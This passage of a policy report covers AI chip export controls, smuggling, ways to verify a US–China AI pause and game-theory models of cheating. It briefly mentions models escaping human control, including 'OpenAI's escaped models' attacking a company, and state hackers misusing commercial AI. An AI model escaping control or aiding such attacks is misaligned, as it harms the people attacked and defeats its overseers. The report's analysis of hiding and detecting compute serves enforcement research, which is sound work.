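Less is known about Iran. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a reported speed of 0.56 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which eight or nine H100s could match on the same type of arithmetic. Iran may have obtained better hardware since then, but there is no reliable public count. Iranian government-backed hackers have also used American models. In January 2025 Google reported that they used Gemini more than any other country's government-backed hackers did, for tasks such as researching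 targets and writing deceptive messages.

North Korea may have a large AI data centre, but there is no public evidence of one. Its use of other countries' models is easier to document. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get remote programming jobs at American companies and to do the work once hired. Their salaries help to fund the government. The workers needed only laptops and accounts, because Claude ran on chips in someone else's data centre.

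### What 1,000 chips could do

Suppose North Korea smuggled in the 1,000 H100s from the earlier example of the front company in Malaysia. At 2025 prices they would cost about $31 million, or 2% of the $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency that the FBI says North Korean hackers stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. They might also be easy to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site for 1,000 would use about a tenth of that power and could look like an ordinary building.

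For training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about what DeepSeek used for the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, so North Korea could in principle train a model of that size in three months. It would also need good data and skilled engineers, and few people outside the leading companies have managed a training run that large.

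Frontier models need much more compute. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. The 1,000 chips would need about 20 months to train GPT-4 and about 40 years to train Grok 4. Better methods will let the same chips train better models over time. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared 21 months after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about a seventh of the compute. But the leading companies will have better models by then, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 appeared.

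Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each can hold the model. Compressing each weight to half a byte lowers the model's quality somewhat but lets it fit on one server.

The 1,000 chips would fill 125 such servers. DeepSeek has reported that each of its own servers, with eight similar chips, produces about 14,800 fragments of text a second. If each North Korean server produced only a tenth of that, the 125 together would produce about 185,000 a second. That would be enough to run about 3,700 AI agents at once, each writing 50 fragments a second, which is faster than any person types. A cluster far too small to compete at the frontier could support a very large hacking operation.

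Denying North Korea those chips would still be worthwhile, because North Korea could then run fewer agents. But restricting chips would not keep the model out of the country, and North Korea could start using it with a single server.

### Ways to enforce the controls

A registry of who owns each chip and where it is would make missing chips easier to notice. Existing information is too patchy for this. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China without naming their owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners elsewhere. A registry could track new chips fairly well because few factories make them, but it would not find those already smuggled.

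Location checks, which time a chip's replies to a trusted server, could show sooner that a registered chip had moved. A chip taken to Shenzhen, in southern China, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner could delay the chip's reply but could not speed it up. A secret key inside the chip would stop a different machine from answering in its place, unless someone extracted the key.

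A smuggler could disconnect the chip. The seller would know from the missing reply that something was wrong, but would not get the chip back. The main benefit would be that the seller could then refuse to sell that buyer more chips, so the check would be most useful against companies that smuggle repeatedly. Regular checks might have exposed Megaspeed's missing chips long before there were 50,000 of them. The checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

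Nvidia already has software for this, called Fleet Intelligence, and Huang told senators it would help detect smuggling. When Nvidia described the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. A smuggler would choose not to, so a voluntary system is mainly useful to honest owners who want to prove where their chips are.

More enforcement staff would help with cases that software misses. In 2025 the Commerce Department had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the alleged shipments passed. Officers on site can open servers, count chips and ask to see electricity bills. But they need the host government's cooperation, and smugglers can move to a country with fewer inspections.

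In a customer check, the seller finds out before a sale who owns the buyer, where the money comes from and whether the buyer has enough space and electricity for the order. If the indictment in the Super Micro case is right, the buyer lacked the space, which should have raised suspicion. But checks work badly when the seller's staff are part of the scheme, as prosecutors say they were. An outside auditor or a government official would be harder to fool.

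Some of these measures are already compulsory. The November rule requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to look for Chinese ownership or control among their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion. No law yet requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, part of the pending defence bill, would require either location checks or inventory checks, but these would not begin until the Commerce Department had written the detailed rules.

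### What denial has delayed

The controls have greatly reduced how much compute China has. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, were equivalent to about 2 million H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million. China would probably have bought many more if it could. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the looser American rule of January 2026 could allow sales of up to a million H200s, which would provide more compute than Huawei's entire output this year. Decisions about legal sales can therefore matter more than smuggling. Beijing has since blocked most of those chips, so China's current shortage is partly its own choice.

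Chip restrictions have not kept Chinese models more than several months behind American ones. The gap could widen if AI agents take over most AI research, because a country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many agents of the same kind. Chinese companies would then find it harder to keep up by copying released American models, because American companies would be making discoveries faster than they released models.

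Russia, Iran and North Korea are much further from training a leading model, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to chip controls. All three also have fewer AI researchers, and Iran and North Korea have much smaller economies. The controls have done little to delay their use of AI for hacking and fraud, because they can use downloaded models or paid accounts.

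## Could each side tell whether the other was cheating?

Export controls have to work without China's help. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would put inspectors from each country inside the other's data centres, which would make most chips much easier to track. But a government that wanted to hide chips could do so more effectively than a smuggler, because it would control its own customs officers, police and courts.

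*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) divides the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the AI work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it leaves out universities and individuals with a few chips.

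In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements, sorting their measures by whether they track new chips, find chips that already exist, or stop forbidden work in data centres that inspectors can enter. Most of the proposals concentrate on the last of these. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count. Officials would record each one at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Very few factories can make these chips, so if one refused to cooperate, the other members would know which one to shut out of the supply chain.

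For existing chips, each country would declare what it had, and inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this could begin immediately because it needs no new technology. However, each country would have to let the inspectors in. A rival would learn from the count where the country's data centres are and how powerful they are, which could help with military planning, but the count would not expose the models. Checking chip locations remotely would require fewer visits, but it would work only on chips with suitable security features.

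If officials can track every new chip, they mainly have to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. That search would still be hard. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could find more. Sales records show who owns most of the other chips, but not where those chips are.

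Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the cluster size below which a method stops working. For satellites this is about 10,000 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would require countries to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller. Inspectors could enforce that limit at sites they knew about, but nobody has a dependable way to find every undeclared site of that size. As training methods improve, small clusters will become more dangerous, so an agreement will depend more on searches for small undeclared sites, which are the least reliable.

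The other two tasks have a crude solution if monitoring fails. Members could switch off the power at a data centre they could not verify, or stop production at a factory they could not track, but they could not shut down a site that nobody had found.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

After counting the chips in a data centre, inspectors still have to find out how they are being used, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model.

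One method is to compare the work a data centre reports with the work it could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can do:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. If its declared jobs add up to only 80% of that, 2 × 10²⁴ operations are missing, which is twice the largest training run that MIRI's treaty would allow. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same gap would be only 2% of the month's work, so inspectors would need more precise estimates at larger sites. They would get these from power meters and other sensors, which reveal little about the models themselves.

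The operator's list of jobs also has to be accurate. Inspectors could check it by rerunning a random sample on computers that both countries trust. If 1% of the recorded pieces of work were false and inspectors reran 300 pieces, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one false one. Reruns are difficult because AI chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation. They also require the operator's code and data, which companies guard closely.

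*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* offers a way to protect those secrets. Devices called network taps would record evidence of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would examine it later in a room with no outside connection. The operator could keep the data until then, while the inspectors held a short code calculated from it. If anyone changed the data, it would no longer match the code. Ideally, the only information to leave the room would be whether the records matched. Neither country would have to trust a chip made by the other, but both would have to guard the equipment and check its wiring.

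Security features inside the chips could provide the most exact record of what the chips did, but they would also require the most trust in whoever designed and made them. That trust would be hard to establish, as China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 suggests. Many existing chips might also need replacing.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices did not exist when they wrote in July 2025. Engineers have since started building some of them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification, and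 its one-rack pilot is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Still, a government would want to see tests like Lucid's before relying on these devices.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might talk. If each had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. Staff on a secret government project would probably be less willing to talk than this assumes, and would not decide independently, but the calculation shows why large projects are harder to keep secret.

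An agreement could protect people who report violations and let inspectors interview staff. Governments would also keep spying on each other. These methods are ready now, and they can reveal hidden sites and false declarations. But nobody knows how well they would work, and a government that learns something from a spy may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

Baker and colleagues combine all this into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed.

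| Layer | What it does | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Some features are common; reliable verification needs more research and perhaps new chips | Models, code and data, unless the records stay encrypted |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | Pilot stage; large systems need new equipment | Anything that passes between chips, unless the analysis stays sealed |
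| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work adds up to what the chips could do | Needs better estimates and trusted computers for reruns | Little from the sensors; code and data during reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Could start soon | Whatever the employee discloses |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start soon | Trade secrets, if questions go beyond compliance |
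| National intelligence | Collects evidence without the other country's consent | Already in use | Anything the spies find, including unrelated secrets |

The reports that developers already file under domestic rules provide some of the information needed for these checks. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that such reports cannot replace outside inspection.

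In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander disputes some critics' view that Plan A's chip tracking is a "global panopticon". He calls the tracking "trustless", meaning that neither country could break the deal even if it wanted to. That is too strong while finding hidden sites depends on spies and whistleblowers. How intrusive the tracking would be depends on the size of the clusters inspected. Inspecting data centres with thousands of chips would affect few companies, but looking for every cluster of 17 would intrude on many more people. Baker and colleagues also warn that a device that can shut down chips could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

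### How many chips a government could hide

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary of the plan, gives 98.5% as the share of chips that the two governments could track. In its own analysis, the AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and America's enforcement are competent. That would leave 98.6% to 99.9% accounted for, so the summary's 98.5% is close to the pessimistic end.

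The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents. The middle estimate was about 1.5 million when the plan came out, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later. In the branch of the story where China runs a covert project, the project has about 500,000, or one in every 400 worldwide. About half the world's compute would be used for AI research, so the covert project would have roughly a two-hundredth as much as all the open research.

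These are judgements about a future effort to cheat, and there is little to test them against. Chip smuggling is a rough comparison. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 works out at around 3% of the world's AI compute, more than double the top of Plan A's range. Under a deal, the two governments would have much better records than American officials have now, but a government hiding chips would have more money and authority than smugglers do.

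In *Plan A*, a post on what remains to be studied, Larsen (2026) writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. He wants more research on how to prevent, deter and detect such projects. In an online discussion, one of the authors wrote that by 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and inspection methods that protect secrets would make the team very confident that no covert project existed. Neither technology is ready yet. Without them, the author was less sure but still thought it very likely that someone would detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

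An author also warned that covert projects become "much more worrying" if the deal begins when AI is already doing much of AI research. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming. If OpenAI and Anthropic automate their research by 2028, as they expect, a deal in 2029 would come too late for the estimate to apply.

The same hidden chips would matter more under MIRI's halt than in the early years of Plan A. A small secret project falls further behind while legal AI keeps improving, but it can start to catch up once legal development stops. Plan A would also stop legal development for five years, starting in 2035.

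### How long there would be to respond

Detecting a secret project is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time there would be. In the model, a leader and a follower that is six months behind agree to pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time available the response window.

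The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying is fast when the gap is wide, but it slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. If G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, a simple version of the model gives:

months to catch up = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

If copying is at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up over time, starts from the same 12 months.

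The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause, even while nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating at month 24 begins its own research four times as fast as it could have at month 0, and would catch up in 5.74 months.

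To see when cooperation stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each outcome a value. If both countries pause, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. A country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2. If p is the chance of catching the cheat in time, cheating is worth:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This equals 2.5 when p is about 0.32, so a 32% chance of timely detection makes compliance as attractive as cheating.

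Monitoring finds cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). With a 12-month window, reaching 32% takes a rate of about 0.032 a month, or one finding every 31 months. In Gan's model, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, or about 0.86 at this rate. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, reaching 32% takes a window of at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

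| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, paying for enough monitoring leaves each country worse off than it would be in a race.

### What would make an agreement last longer

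Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect of the changes Gan tests. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford twice the rate of detection and would need a window of only 3.45 months. Cooperation would then hold through month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that research over the next few years could reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises.

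The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. Gan estimates that this would make the pause safer, raising the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating would become slightly less tempting, and each country would give up slightly more to prevent it.

| Change to the example | Shortest workable window | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|
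| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal a country's secrets and make it less safe. If a government weighed that risk as heavily as the resources spent on monitoring, the total burden would double, and in this example no agreement could begin. Sealed analysis rooms and similar protections may therefore matter as much as cheap sensors.

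All the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence exists for the values of cooperation and cheating, or for the monitoring cost. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Changing the assumed dangers can also change the result considerably. In one version with a much more dangerous race, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because at first the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating by restarting a race it might not survive.

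The 32% detection rate is also a very low standard, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a violation in time would need six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would buy in Gan's example. The model also leaves out false alarms and disputes over evidence, which would be common if much of the evidence came from spies.

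Some of the assumptions favour an agreement. The follower in Gan's model relies heavily on copying, and its own research produces only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Gan also tested stronger followers, and China's ratio falls between two of those cases. Cooperation lasts until month 8.0 in one and month 2.5 in the other.

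Other assumptions make cheating look too effective. The model assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, but when Gan continues the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to develop AI better than top human experts. Overtaking matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or threaten the other country.

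### A five-year pause

Plan A would hold its ceiling on AI fixed from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, cooperation ends less than a third of the way through a pause that long. Halving the cost of monitoring would not make it last the full five years. If the same equations are carried forward, the window would fall to 3.45 months at about month 37, and adding matched safety research would extend cooperation only to about month 42.

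Plan A also differs from the example in ways that could shorten cooperation further. The United States and China would raise the ceiling together, so they might enter the pause with equally capable models. A country that cheated would then be ahead at once, and how long cooperation lasted would depend on how large a lead it needed for a decisive advantage. If it needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation would hold until month 12.4. If six months were enough, the agreement could not start. On the other hand, Plan A's pause begins when AIs reach the level of top human experts and might make inspection much cheaper, while Gan's begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers.

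The two governments could control the growth in compute. Gan's window shrinks because a cheating country has more chips to use every month. A hidden site that could not get new chips would not speed up in this way, so the shrinking window is mainly a problem when a government turns its declared data centres to forbidden research. Inspectors stationed there might notice within days. The governments could also keep the window from shrinking if they stopped adding chips during the pause. Plan A instead relies on building more data centres, so its inspectors would have to get better every year that the pause lasted.

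## Would Washington and Beijing agree, and stay in?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what either of them builds and had no joint rule on chips. MIRI's halt and Plan A would each require far more, and both governments would have to keep to the deal for a decade or longer.

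### What the two presidents have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations shortly before the September visit.

After that visit, each government published its own list of results. The Chinese foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. That item sets up a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. No item on the Chinese list restricts AI development, chips or sales to other countries.

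The American version is almost the same, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but Beijing's list still calls it AI.

A bigger problem is that neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If OpenAI's escaped models had attacked a Chinese company in July, Washington could have decided that a failed test at a private firm did not count and said nothing, and Beijing could have taken the silence for a cover-up.

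Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the November talks as still to come and reported that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced a full session since.

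The two governments also gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent added that the two leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither point appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In its one sentence on AI, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

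In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers much more. But nobody has explained how either country would check that the other is complying, and the understanding would not slow the development of AI.

### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants to avoid an AI disaster, but it usually puts staying ahead of China first. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Straits Times reported that at the summit later that month he accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On November 19, a day before his remark about joint guardrails, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the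 United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These positions can be compatible, since a president can reject a global regulator and still make a deal with one rival. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took roughly this position in September, when he supported dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection clearly applies to MIRI's treaty, which would have an international body police training runs. It might not apply to a two-country deal, though it would still be hard to persuade Washington to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

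The administration also considers talking to China compatible with tightening chip controls. The Commerce Department acted against remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative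 Chinese outlet.

The essay may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. On November 27, Qiushi's website reprinted many of the essay's proposals in *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), but not its warning about human survival.

Qing Yuan also complains that some countries have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls, split the AI supply chain, and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and blames this conduct for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay's proposals are modest. Governments would start with less sensitive subjects such as disease monitoring and disaster relief, help poorer countries get computing power, and let each country choose how to regulate AI.

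China would therefore probably want relief from chip controls in return for limits on its own AI. Washington would find that difficult to offer, especially with Congress about to write stricter controls into law. The offer may also lose value over time, because China would give up less for American chips as it became able to make more of its own. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators expected that further controls would only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

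### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Even if both governments came to fear losing control of AI, they might still race. That would depend on whether each would hold back if it were sure the other was doing the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends on penalties for cheating, while in a trust dilemma reassurance may be enough.

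Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions used to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both are true, a government that saw its rival about to win would have a reason to attack first. Racing would also leave less time to make the AI safe, and so much power in a few hands could destroy democracy in the winning country. They conclude that a country should prefer a world in which nobody races to one in which it races alone.

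Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the race is. As an illustration, suppose that a country gets 5 points for winning with a superintelligence it can control, 3 if both countries hold back, 0 if its rival wins, and −10 if AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe for everyone. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, racing alone is worth:

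5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 5 − 15p

This is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint when p is more than 2/15, or about 13%. The table shows the values for the United States above and below that threshold. China's values are the same with the two countries' roles swapped.

| What the two countries do | Value to the US if the risk is 10% | Value to the US if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
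| The US races and China holds back | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1.25 | 0 |
| The US holds back and China races | −1 | −2 |

At a 10% chance of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (3.5 instead of 3) or races (1.25 instead of −1). At 20%, it is a trust dilemma, because the United States would rather join China in holding back than race alone. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe includes both figures. If a government counted human extinction as −100 instead of −10, the dividing line between the two dilemmas would fall to about 2%.

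Katzke and Futerman therefore have to assume that both governments take the danger seriously and that each knows the other does. In this example, a government that puts the risk at 5% will race. A rival that knows this will race too, even if it puts the risk at 20%, because holding back alone is worse.

They also require that neither country be too confident of winning. If the United States expected to win a two-way race four times out of five, it would value that race at 4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p. When p is below about 7%, this is more than 3, so the United States would prefer an open race to any halt, whatever reassurance China offered.

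Such confidence is harder to justify than it was. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of who would reach superintelligence first, but a narrow gap gives Washington more reason to negotiate. Supporters of export controls hope a wider lead will persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it could also make Washington less interested in a deal.

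Even a trust dilemma can end in a race. If the risk is 20% and the chance that China holds back is q, holding back is worth 3q − 2 × (1 − q) to the United States, and racing is worth 2q. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if q is more than two-thirds.

Inspections would lower that requirement. Suppose each country had an even chance of discovering cheating in time to race on equal terms. A country would then lose an average of 1 point instead of 2 if the other cheated, and gain an average of 1 point instead of 2 if it cheated itself. Holding back would be worth 3q − (1 − q), and racing would be worth q, so the United States would need to be only one-third confident that China would hold back. Because inspections help with both dilemmas, the difference between them is smaller in practice than in theory. Gan's main example is a prisoner's dilemma that monitoring can solve for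 a time.

### Why sceptics doubt there will be a deal

James Andrew Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, has taken part in negotiations with China. When asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he said "the short answer is no," according to China Daily. He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

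Both of his objections are serious. The payoff example shows how one unworried government can spoil a deal for both. AI negotiators also have no measure of a model's danger as good as the missile launcher counts available to arms negotiators in the 1970s. Training compute is only a rough substitute.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspections can make a country less safe, which is a more general reason for doubt. Sometimes the least monitoring that would reassure one country is more than the other can safely allow, so no agreement is possible even if both want one.

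They test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. Iraq is a good example of the danger. American intelligence used the United Nations inspection mission there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so he had reason to fear inspectors even apart from the weapons he was hiding.

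The same problem could arise with AI. A list of data centres would also be a list of targets for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between superpowers. A search for hidden chips would be even more sensitive, because inspectors would want to enter military and intelligence sites.

However, satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring them would reveal little to a rival. Similarly, in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers that each could already see from space. An AI agreement limited to very large data centres would have the best chance of avoiding Coe and Vaynman's problem. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would be much harder to reconcile with military secrecy. A government might accept more exposure if it were frightened enough of losing control of AI, but neither government has seemed that frightened.

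Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally. She thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Sheehan, who spoke at the same event as Lewis, hopes for something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. He suggested that experts from the two countries compare ways of containing AI systems and of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such exchanges would not restrain anyone, but they could bring the two governments' views of the risk closer together, which would address one of Lewis's objections.

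### Why agreements last or collapse

Past agreements have failed for different reasons, and good inspections would have prevented only some of the failures.

| Agreement | How members checked it | How long it lasted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites and other remote surveillance | 30 years | The US left to build missile defences |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | No routine inspections | Still in force | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |
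| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1988 | Inspections until 2001, then mainly satellites | 31 years | The US accused Russia of building a banned missile, and left |
| START treaties, 1994 | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | About 30 years | Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Frequent inspections | Less than three years | The US left although inspectors had found Iran in compliance |

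The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century, but the Soviet Union, which helped write it, broke it by running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats while exposing secrets about biological defences and commercial research, which is very close to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

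Under Iran's nuclear deal, by contrast, inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump thought the terms were too weak and withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Trump could leave more easily because President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Beijing has reason to remember this, since Trump is now offering it joint guardrails.

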